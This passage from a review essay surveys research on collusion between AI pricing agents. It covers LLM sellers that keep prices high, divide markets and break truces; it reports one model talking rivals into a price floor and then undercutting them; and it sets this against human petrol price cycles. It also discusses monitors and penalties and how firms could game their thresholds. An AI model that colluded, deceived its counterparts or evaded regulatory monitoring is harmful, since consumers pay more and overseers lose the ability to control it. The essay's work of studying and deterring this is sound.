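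These agreements were often short-lived. Talking helps sellers settle on a price, but each can still gain by undercutting the others. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a run in which every agent was paying $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon's finding that Claude Opus 5 broke truces 11 times in total, GPT twice and Kimi once.

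Opus 5 had also at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar coordination. Emails like these between real firms would be evidence of an agreement, unlike tacit price matching. But Vending-Bench agents have instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so the results may overstate how readily models would collude under milder instructions.

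### Rivals with different goals and information

Most of these agents faced copies of themselves with the same instructions, but real competitors will differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences matter. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, and the instructions controlled each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to plan.

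Two patient agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. With one of each, the price was 10% above the competitive price. As in the repeated game, a short-sighted seller is more inclined to undercut, which gives its rival less reason to hold the high price. A seller also cannot credibly threaten to punish price cuts that it cannot reliably detect, and giving one seller poorer data on past prices reduced the gap to 7%.

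Adding sellers also made collusion harder, but only beyond three. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise from two sellers to three may partly reflect a lower baseline, since the competitive price normally falls as sellers join. When one of two sellers was a Q-learning program, prices were only 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still adapting.

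Differences in model size hardly mattered. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter version of the model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices took longer to settle but still ended up 21% above the competitive level. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

### Four sellers from four companies

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in a four-firm version of the same simulated market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They saw the prices of the last 20 periods and could not communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods of each run.

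| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
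| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low index in this table can result from very high prices as well as from competition. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted to around 3, which was so far above the monopoly price that most buyers left the market. Those who stayed paid more than a cartel would have charged, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

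Something similar happened in four of the all-Gemini runs. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in those runs none of them changed its price. Each seller then earned about 0.03 per period. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, but under the market's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54. This is an extreme form of failed learning because it hurts both buyers and sellers.

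Punishment does not seem to have kept prices up in the more profitable markets either. Lee counted how often a seller lowered its price right after a rival newly undercut it. After period 30, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Both had mostly stopped changing their prices by then, which fits the weak retaliation in Fish and colleagues' data.

Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each type was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Adding Gemini to a market of Claude or DeepSeek sellers appeared to raise profits, but neither increase was statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

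Gemini's opening price was the highest, and so was the price at which it stopped cutting, so it tended to set the price level for everyone. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. In mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Fish and colleagues had seen the same thing with two copies of GPT-4, one given the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. Both charged supracompetitive prices, but the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. This could matter for liability, because the firm whose agent leads prices up may not be the one that profits most.

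### Why the studies seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues found that variety among sellers mostly protects buyers, while Lee found that on average it does not, but the two studies varied different things. In Keppo and colleagues' study, the differences that weakened collusion took away a seller's reason to hold a high price or its ability to see what its rival was doing. Lee's sellers had the same goal and price history and differed only in the model. The closest comparison in Keppo and colleagues' study is the pairing of a larger model with a smaller one, where prices also stayed high.

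The two studies also found similar effects with four sellers when both used DeepSeek. Keppo and colleagues measured an 11% price increase, and Lee's DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price. Lee's four Claude sellers charged over 40% more, so the choice of model could account for much of the gap between the studies. However, the studies used different versions of DeepSeek, so the match may be partly luck.

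Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, provide more evidence that information matters. They studied a harsher market, where every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Agents that set a price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents received summaries of their own past profits. Every 25 periods, they assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program used those probabilities to draw the actual prices. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. The researchers suggest that a full price history makes a shared high price easy to recognise and keep, whereas agents given a summary of profits treat a high price that failed simply as a reason to charge less.

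Hiding prices from only one seller is less effective than hiding them from both. When one agent saw everything and the other could not see its rival's prices, the first often posted a high price and the second learned to charge slightly less. The first then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. Prices kept moving, but both sellers could keep them above cost.

### One seller that prices by a simple rule

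Some firms will continue to set prices by hand, and theory suggests that even one of them can make high prices hard to sustain. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a repeated market in which N sellers have no costs, prices run from 0 to 1 and the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. The sellers' AI agents have reached an equilibrium, where the price may be as high as 1. Then one seller replaces its agent with a person who follows a no-regret rule, which means that in the long run the seller earns at least as much as any fixed price would have earned against the same rivals.

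Let c be that seller's average profit after the change, and let F(p) be the share of rounds in which every rival charges more than p. A fixed price of p would have earned p · F(p). The no-regret seller earns at least this much, so F(p) can't be larger than c/p. Adding up F(p) over all prices gives the average of the rivals' lowest price, and therefore

average market price ≤ c + ∫ (c/p) dp, with p running from c to 1, = c · (1 + ln(1/c)).

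The profit c must be small when there are many sellers. Together they earn at most 1, and in the original equilibrium no seller could have gained by switching to another rule. So if they all earned the same before the change, c is at most 1/N and the price is at most (ln N + 1)/N. This limit on the price is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, up to a constant factor, for any seller that earned no more than the median.

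With two sellers the formula gives 0.85, so the rule offers buyers little protection in the type of market Fish and colleagues studied. There are also two important exceptions in which the price can stay close to 1. The first is when the seller that switches was the most profitable one, because the others may be using threats to keep one another from changing their prices. The second is when the AI agents know which seller has switched and reach a new equilibrium that takes this into account.

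Several simple sellers keep the price down more effectively than one. If M of them follow no-regret rules, the long-run price is at most M/e^(M−1) whatever the others do, which is about 0.41 for three sellers and 0.09 for five. All this assumes that people who set prices by hand do about as well as a no-regret rule, which is a common but simplified way to model them.

### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

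Small changes in wording had large effects on prices, so a warning in the instructions is an obvious remedy to try. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared a warning with two other remedies, using Fish and colleagues' market and prompts. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 for the agents and ran each combination of remedy and prompt seven times.

With the profit prompt and no remedy, the average price was 1.73, and all seven runs ended above the competitive price of 1.47. A warning that the market was under surveillance reduced the average to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

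The second remedy was a penalty that the simulated regulator deducted from the firm's profit in each period. The penalty was φX, where X is the firm's total overcharge so far and φ is the probability of detection, which depends on average prices. Nobody told the agents about the penalty, so they saw only that high prices earned less. The average price fell to 1.51, and prices in three of the seven runs were above the competitive level.

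The third remedy added a seller that chose its price at random, centred on 1.47. The two agents' average price fell to about 1.33, below that market's competitive level of 1.38. This was the largest reduction, but any extra seller puts downward pressure on prices, so it isn't clear how much was due to disrupted coordination. A price below the competitive level may also be lower than a regulator wants. The penalty doesn't change the market's structure, but a real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate.

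Changing the original task lowered prices more than adding the warning did. With the undercutting prompt and no remedy, Garra's agents charged 1.40 on average. But when Fish and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-4, the average was 1.69, well above the competitive price. Instructions that keep one model's prices competitive may therefore fail with another model.

Other tests of warnings also had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Lee summarises a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. In that study, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

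### Are the simulated markets too simple?

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities. Costs never change, no competitor enters and the agent only sets a price. Real sellers deal with seasons, shortages and unpredictable customers, which make it harder to tell whether a rival has cut its price or demand has fallen. On this view, the high prices could be a product of an unusually simple market.

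Prices have stayed high under several of these complications. Fish and colleagues made demand vary at random and gave one firm a better product, and prices remained above the competitive level. They also tested an auction in which two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. In a one-off auction, competing agents would bid the item's full value. Agents whose instructions emphasised the benefit of low bids often bid well below that, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value at the auctioneer's expense. When the instructions emphasised winning, the profit was 0.6%. Cartels also formed in Vending-Bench, which is much less tidy than either market.

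Simple experiments can also leave out things that make collusion easier. Fish and colleagues deliberately blocked every channel of communication except prices, and they cite Andon Labs' results as a sign that the problem could be worse where agents can send messages.

Firms may have good reason to use these agents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that language models earned more than many standard learning algorithms because they adapted faster. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

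The experiments show that language models can raise prices without any instruction to collude, and that the size of the harm varies greatly with the model and the set-up. They do not measure how often this happens in practice, and Keppo and colleagues note that such deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The closest field evidence is still the study of German petrol stations, which adopted their pricing software years before these models existed.

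## Sellers that divide the market between them

Rival sellers can stop competing without settling on a common price if each takes a product, a region or a group of customers and leaves the rest to the others. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined 329 million euros. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) write in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that the companies had divided geographic markets between them, exchanged commercially sensitive information and agreed not to poach each other's employees.

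Prices alone may not reveal such an arrangement. When two sellers offer the same good, an investigator can check whether their prices match or follow each other. Once the sellers have divided the market, each good has only one seller, so there is no second price to compare. A good may also have only one seller for an innocent reason, such as one firm making it more cheaply than anyone else.

### A market with two goods

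In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave language models a market in which two firms can each make two goods, A and B. In this Cournot market, the firms choose quantities, and the price of each good is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the number of units they make of it together.

Suppose every unit costs 50 to make. If a firm makes q units of a good and its rival makes r, the firm earns (50 − (q + r)/2) · q from that good. Its earnings are highest at q = 50 − r/2. If both firms sell both goods, each therefore makes 33.3 units of each good. If each firm sells only one good, and a different one from its rival, r is zero and it makes 50 units. The first two rows of the table compare the results. In the other rows, each firm makes one good more cheaply than its rival does.

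| Cost of a firm's own good / the other good | Conduct | Price | Output of each good | Profit of each firm | Gain of all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | Compete | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 50 / 50 | Divide | 75 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 40 / 50 | Compete | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| 40 / 50 | Divide | 70 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 40 / 70 | Compete | 70 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

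When the two firms have equal costs, dividing the market makes buyers lose 972, while the firms together gain only 278. The remaining 694 goes to no one, so the outcome is inefficient as well as harmful.

Each firm is tempted to return to the good it gave up, because making 25 units of it would earn the firm an extra 312 in that round. If the rival responded by competing in both goods from then on, the firm would earn 139 less in every later round than under the division. The division therefore holds if firms give the next round at least 0.69 of the weight they give the present one. The firms could earn the same profits with a weight of only 0.53 if both kept making both goods and restricted output. But a division is easier to police, because any sale of the wrong good breaks it, whereas a small increase in a rival's output can look like weak demand.

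Dividing the market causes a much smaller net loss when the firms' costs differ. At costs of 40 and 50, competing firms already devote 64% of their output to their cheaper good. Complete division still costs buyers 889, but the firms gain 711. The cheaper producer of each good now makes all of it, which offsets most of the loss from lower output.

When the firms' costs are 40 and 70, competition alone leads to complete specialisation. A lone seller would charge 70, and at that price the other firm has nothing to gain by entering. The last two rows of the table are identical even though one describes collusion and the other competition, so an investigator would need to know the firms' costs to tell them apart.

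### Language models that split the market

Lin and colleagues were the first to study language models in a Cournot market. Two copies of the same model ran the firms for 50 rounds, without knowing how many there would be. They saw their own costs and profits, their market shares and the prices of the last 15 rounds, and they kept written plans from one round to the next. They could not exchange messages.

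The researchers measured market division using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With two firms, the index ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a single seller. They measured harm by dividing the buyers' gain by what it would have been under competition.

In a run with GPT-4.1 and costs of 40 and 50, the index reached 1 for both goods, and buyers kept about 73% of the gain they would have had under competition, compared with 67% under full collusion. The firms also divided the market when costs were 49 and 50. The cost difference can hardly explain that division, since competing firms would have split each good almost equally. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

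The models got the idea partly from their instructions, which mentioned that making little or none of a product could be justified if it raised profit. It is unclear why the firms stayed in separate markets. Lin and colleagues observed that firms never returned to a good they had left, and inferred that the agents expected retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent reminded itself to watch for "sudden retaliation", but another described leaving a product as committing to the more profitable market, and a Claude agent considered going back.

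Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that outcomes like these cannot show whether a threat of punishment sustains them. They forced one firm in a pricing game to deviate, as Calvano and colleagues had done with Q-learners. Only one of nine models that had received instructions but no market training punished the deviation. Lin and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results are good evidence of market division and, for some models, of harm, but weaker evidence of collusion sustained by punishment. Competition authorities treat agreements to divide markets as illegal, but these agents had made no agreement.

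### Written rules and enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same market to test whether rules could stop sellers from dividing it. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with one another. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

The first regime had no governance. In the second, the instructions prohibited coordinating output, specialising in some products and leaving others to a competitor, and restricting output to raise prices. They also warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but breaking the rules had no consequences.

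The third regime had a public rulebook that listed every status a firm could have and what would change it. One program monitored the market for synchronised changes in output, unusually similar quantities, high concentration and specialisation, and another applied the penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension during which it could not produce. Firms could recover their standing by diversifying. Each round, every firm read a notice giving its own status and its rival's.

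The researchers graded each run by how far it exceeded the competitive benchmark on the concentration index and the coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation here measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the goods, from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete specialisation. A run counted as severe if its coefficient of variation was more than 150% above the benchmark, if its concentration index was more than 80% above it, or if both passed lower thresholds. At costs of 40 and 50, a firm meets the first criterion if it puts more than about 84% of its output into one good.

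| Grade of collusion | No governance | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 runs | 10 runs | 43 runs |
| Moderate | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| Strong | 19 | 22 | 17 |
| Severe | 45 (50%) | 40 (44.4%) | 5 (5.6%) |

Written rules made little difference overall, and their effect varied by model. On a scale where 1 is mild and 4 is severe, average severity fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Enforced rules lowered the average in all six pairings. Pairing different models did not reliably stop them from dividing the market.

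### Why penalties might succeed where instructions fail

As in the two-seller market, an instruction alone does not change the profits, but a penalty does. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the table of costs and profits, a firm with costs of 40 and 50 gains 356 a round from division. A 35% fine on its profit of 1,800 would cost it 630, so the fine deters if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. At the 75% rate, 26% of rounds would be enough.

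The threat alone did not deter most firms. The programs imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so many agents must have changed their behavior only after a warning or a fine. Agents may not need to understand a penalty to respond to it. In Garra's pricing experiment, a hidden penalty lowered prices, although a search of the agents' plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

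Penalties also have to be large enough to deter collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which a language model acting as a warden set the fines. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, and the profit-gain index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms colluded less as the penalty rose, and collusion approached zero at high penalties.

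Instructions can reduce collusion in some settings. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion in a pricing game, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. Yet the same model divided the market more under written rules. The results may differ because a seller who sets prices can obey by charging less, whereas a firm in the two-good market has to make more of the good that costs it more to produce.

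The enforced regime also combined penalties with better information. Its notices told firms in every round where they stood and advised them to diversify, while the written rules never changed. Comparing the three regimes therefore cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would help separate them.

### Did buyers benefit?

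The grades measure how the firms divided production, not what buyers paid. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that in an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If each firm made 80 units of the good it could produce more cheaply and 5 of the other, the price would be 57.5, below the competitive 63.3. The run would still be graded as severe collusion, even though buyers would be better off than under competition.

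The grading can also miss firms that keep prices high. If each firm made 35 units of its cheaper good and 25 of the other, the price would be 70, the same as under complete division, and each firm would earn 1,550, more than the 1,444 it would earn by competing. Yet both measures would be below their competitive benchmarks, and the grade would be "no evidence" of collusion. The monitor might catch such firms if their quantities stayed too similar, but the grading would not. Because the monitor and the grading both relied on concentration and specialisation, firms could improve their grades by avoiding the penalties without necessarily lowering prices.

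*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* concludes that profits stayed above the competitive level even with enforcement, but the profit figures do not establish this. The "profit excess" in *Institutional AI* matches the two firms' profit over a whole run divided by their competitive profit for a single round, minus one. Average profit under enforcement was 66,815, or about 23 rounds of competitive profit, but the runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so it was below the competitive level. Without governance, average profit was 79,829, or 27.6 rounds' worth, which is above the competitive level only if the runs ended by round 27. The experiment gives strong evidence that the enforced regime reduced market division, but it does not show how much buyers gained, if at all.

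### A monitor that knows the market

The monitor's thresholds relied on the competitive benchmark. The researchers could calculate this benchmark but, as in Garra's experiment, a real regulator would have to estimate it. One condition for relief from penalties was a concentration index of 0.65 or less. That is reasonable at costs of 40 and 50, where competition gives an index of 0.54. At costs of 40 and 70, competition gives an index of 1, so the same threshold would deny relief to firms that were only competing.

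The monitor also saw every quantity, had no stake in the result and could not be corrupted. Another program deducted fines automatically, with no appeals or trouble collecting the money. Real firms could dispute the evidence, hide information or adapt to the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage firms to game them and that a two-firm market is a narrow test.

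### Leniency and shared responsibility

Enforcement against human cartels also uses leniency, which gives the first member to confess immunity or a reduced fine. This makes each member worry that another will confess first. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing the arrangement.

Idowu and colleagues suggest offering agents a similar incentive. They describe a rule Banerjee proposed for pricing agents, in which the first seller to cut its price receives a revenue guarantee if its rivals retaliate. An authority could apply the same idea to the two-good market with equal costs by guaranteeing 1,250 a round to the first firm that returned to the good it had given up, payable only if the rival retaliated. Returning would then bring 312 at once and risk nothing later, so each firm would want to go first. In theory, the division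 would collapse and the authority would never have to pay.

Rewarding a change in conduct also avoids a problem with rewarding confessions, because an agent that drifted into specialisation may not recognise what it did as a conspiracy to report. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Agents rewarded for reports might also falsely accuse competitors.

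It can also be hard to decide whom to penalise. A firm that makes only good A does no harm if its rival also sells A. The harm arises when the rival stops selling A, so it results from both firms' conduct together. In one of the GPT-5 Mini runs, a notice from round 25 shows one firm paying 100% of its profits in penalties while the other was in good standing. The first may have stayed specialised after the second diversified, but it alone was being penalised for a division that began with both firms.

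Tracing the conduct to a cause inside an agent is harder still. Idowu and colleagues note that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but that it is extremely difficult to identify which part of a model or its training produced a collusive outcome. Penalising the company that deployed the agent avoids that problem, but may punish the company for behaviour it did not program. Penalising the agent itself works only if the agent remains identifiable. A developer could slightly change a penalised model and deploy it under a new name with a clean record, which the simulated firms could not do.

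## Price cycles that coordinate rivals: petrol in Perth

Rivals have to reach a high price before they can keep it. Each wants another to raise its price first, because the first to do so loses customers to those that wait. In the two-seller market, each seller earns 50 a week at the competitive price of 11 and would earn 500 if both charged 20. But a seller that moves to 20 alone sells nothing that week, while its rival earns 100 by staying at 11.

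Raising prices is less risky for a seller when increases follow a regular schedule. If everyone expects prices to rise on Thursday, a seller that raises its price that day can expect its rivals to do the same. Any other day would work as well, so the choice of day is a convention. Petrol retailers in Perth, Western Australia, settled on such a schedule between 2009 and 2012, and their margins grew. But price cycles, in which sudden rises alternate with gradual cuts, can also appear among sellers that are only competing.

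### How competition can produce a cycle

*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) provides the standard model of a competitive price cycle, called an Edgeworth cycle after an economist who had described similar price movements decades earlier. Two sellers take turns setting a price, and each price stays in force for two periods. Each seller considers only its rival's current price when setting its own, so it cannot punish the rival for earlier prices.

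Suppose the sellers in the two-seller market take turns like this, and both are charging 10, which is what the good costs them. One raises its price to 20. The other goes to 19 and takes all 100 buyers, the first replies with 18, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is back at 10. Over these 11 periods, the seller that raised its price earns 2,000 and the other earns 2,500. Each therefore has a reason to wait at 10 for the other to raise its price, and in Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium each decides at random whether to keep waiting. Eventually one raises its price and the cycle starts again.

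Economists call this cycle competitive because each cut wins customers immediately and no threat keeps the price up. Buyers still pay more than they would in one-shot competition. The two sellers together earn about 410 a period while the price is falling, compared with 100 if both charged 11, although waiting at the bottom lowers that average. Maskin and Tirole also found equilibria in the same model in which the price stays constant and high.

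In a calendar-based cycle, the date determines when prices rise, so sellers can all raise them together without waiting until their margins have disappeared. They can also agree, or come to expect, that cuts between rises will be small. A chart of prices has the same sawtooth shape whether sellers follow the calendar or wait for their margins to disappear.

### Fifteen years of prices in Perth

Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied more than 1.6 million daily prices, covering every petrol station in Perth (687 in total) from 2001 to the start of 2015. The data come from Fuelwatch, a state programme that requires every retailer to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm. The government publishes the prices at 2:30 pm, and stations must charge them for 24 hours from 6 am.

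The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10 to 15% of shoppers used the website each day. The programme gave retailers a complete record of every rival's prices. It also made a mistimed price rise expensive, because a station that raised its price alone had to keep the higher price for a day.

BP, the largest retailer, with about 22% of stations, had restarted the city's price cycle after two earlier collapses. It did so again in April 2009, after a shock to world oil prices. Over the next three years it gradually stopped being the first to raise prices.

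| Period | What BP did | What its main rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2009 | Raised prices on Wednesdays at all its stations | Followed on Thursdays |
| August–November 2009 | Stayed with Wednesdays | Caltex moved to Fridays and the others followed |
| December 2009–February 2010 | Switched to Fridays | The cycle became unstable |
| One week in March 2010 | Skipped Wednesday and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday | Moved to Thursdays the following week |
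| One week about ten weeks later | Skipped Wednesday again and raised prices at 40 stations on Thursday | Caltex joined in, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday |
| 2011 to mid-2012 | Led on Wednesdays with fewer and fewer stations, skipping five more weeks | Learned to move on Thursdays without BP's lead |
| From August 2012 | Raised prices on Thursdays | Raised prices on Thursdays |

Leading was costly for BP, whose prices were 10 to 15% above its rivals' for two days a week from August to November 2009. Byrne and de Roos interpret the Wednesdays BP skipped after March 2010 as experiments, because BP returned to its usual pattern a week later and neither costs nor other market conditions predicted when it would skip. The first skip showed that Coles and Woolworths still needed a leader. In the next two, they raised their prices on Thursday at the same time as BP.

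Rivals could also see from BP's Wednesday rises how far to raise their own prices. In 99% of weeks between March 2010 and August 2012, the typical Thursday price at Caltex exactly matched the typical Wednesday price at BP's leading stations. Coles and Woolworths matched it in at least 90% of weeks. BP limited the cost of leading by using only a few stations, and from 2011 it rotated them so that none became known as expensive.

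### Two cents a day

The retailers also standardised their price cuts. BP first tried daily cuts of exactly 2 cents a litre between April and June 2009 and returned to them in March 2010. A month later, each of the four largest retailers was making the same cut at more than half of its stations. By January 2012 the share was 67% at Caltex and about 90% or more at the other three.

Once the daily cuts had a fixed size, the Thursday price determined prices for the whole week. If the margin is 16 cents on Thursday, six cuts of 2 cents bring it down to 4 by the following Wednesday, for an average of 10 cents over the week. A Thursday margin one cent higher raises the margin by a cent on every day of the week. BP raised the margin at its leading stations from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 in July 2012.

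Retailers kept raising their margins even after BP stopped signalling. Thursday margins rose from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015. A station that overshot the typical Thursday price by 2 cents usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday, which brought it back in line with other stations, so overshooting was a fairly safe way to suggest a higher price.

The average margin across all days rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards, though part of that increase was national. Compared with other Australian cities, Perth's margin rose by 3.49 cents, or 64%, from its level in the months just before the change. When the comparison period starts in 2003 instead, the increase is only 1 cent, or 19%. Every estimate shows that drivers paid more, but the size of the harm depends heavily on the comparison period.

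Retailers that raise prices on the same day and then cut them by the same amount still have an incentive to undercut each other. Byrne and de Roos cite estimates that a station's sales rise by roughly 20% when it lowers its price by 1%. At a price of 140 cents and a margin of 16, cutting one extra cent would raise sales by about 14% and profit by about 7% that day. Something must have discouraged retailers from taking that gain. Simple pricing rules make departures easy to spot, and rivals could respond the next day, but the study does not isolate a punishment, as a simulation can by forcing one seller to cut its price.

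Byrne and de Roos also present no evidence of an agreement. They cannot rule out telephone calls between the retailers, but BP's rivals adopted the new pattern slowly and unevenly, which suggests to them that BP was communicating through its prices. They note that competition law concentrates on direct communication, usually in words. Their findings show that a convention helped cause harm to drivers, but not that the retailers broke the law.

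### Norway's Mondays and Melbourne's delays

From 2004, Norwegian petrol prices jumped every Monday around noon, as Foros and Steen (2013) describe in *Vertical Control and Price Cycles in Gasoline Retailing*. The oil companies had an additional problem, because many stations had local dealers who could each gain by raising prices a little later than the station down the road. The companies normally supported dealers financially when local competition pushed prices down. Headquarters withdrew that support on Mondays, which gave it back control of the price and moved stations to the recommended level together.

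In Melbourne, retailers could change prices at any hour, so they could also bargain over who changed them first. The major retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a platform that collected their station prices every 15 or 30 minutes and shared them among the retailers but not with drivers. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a study of this market from 2007 to 2013 that David Byrne presented.

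BP and Coles led the price rises in Perth. Smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, followed some hours later and won extra customers in the meantime. The delay in effect rewarded them for going along with the rise. If Woolworths took too long, the leaders let prices collapse, and once kept theirs below wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne interprets these collapses as both punishment and a message that the leaders would not accept a longer delay.

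The dispute led to about 18 months of instability, in which the day of the price rise drifted from Wednesday through the weekend to Monday. Drivers who shopped around benefited. The retailers eventually settled on a different pattern. A leader raised prices at a handful of stations, waited for rivals to match, then raised the rest over several days. Margins at the bottom of the cycle were then close to zero, so a retailer gained little by holding out. Margins across the market ended up about 30% higher than at the start.

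The Australian regulator took Informed Sources and the retailers to court in 2014, alleging that the platform let the retailers communicate in near real time. The parties settled in December 2015, and Coles left the platform. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that this raised margins by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and by 3.4 cents at the other retailers, increases of around 50%. The platform kept collecting Coles's prices by hand, so its rivals could still see them. Coles could no longer see theirs quickly, and it began to change its prices less often. Rivals could then raise their own prices with less fear that Coles would undercut them.

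Three of the study's five authors had worked for parties to the case, two for the regulator and one for a retailer. But the finding fits the experiment by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues with language models, in which two sellers both still charged more than cost when prices were hidden from only one of them.

People ran all of these firms. Revenue-management staff set the prices in Melbourne, and much of the instability came from their trying to guess what rivals meant by a price change. The three cases show that sellers can coordinate through the timing of prices, but they don't show that pricing software does so.

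### Cycles among learning programs

*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021) provides some evidence that software can produce price cycles. Klein put two Q-learning programs in Maskin and Tirole's model of a market, where two firms take turns setting prices. When the programs had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a constant high price. With more prices available, they more often settled into cycles in which they gradually undercut each other and then suddenly raised prices, with average prices above the competitive benchmark.

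The number of available prices determines how much a seller gives up by undercutting. Suppose costs are zero and the share of people who buy is 1 − p, where p is the lower price. Two sellers that share the market at the monopoly price of 1/2 earn 0.125 each. If prices come in steps of a sixth, a seller that undercuts must drop to 1/3 and earns 0.222. If the steps are a twenty-fourth, it can charge 11/24 and earn 0.248, nearly the full monopoly profit. A constant price is therefore harder to keep when small cuts are possible.

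A price cycle lets the programs raise prices again after undercutting each other. In Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium, sellers at the bottom of the cycle wait an unpredictable time before raising their prices, whereas a Q-learner that has stopped exploring always responds to a given price in the same way. One program can learn to raise its price while there is still a profit margin, and the other can learn to follow with a slightly lower price, without anyone choosing a day of the week for the increase.

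The short cycles in Calvano and colleagues' experiment show that programs don't have to take turns for price cycles to arise. Both results come from simulations in which costs never change. They show that cycles with high prices can arise without communication, but they are not evidence that Q-learning caused the cycles at real petrol stations.

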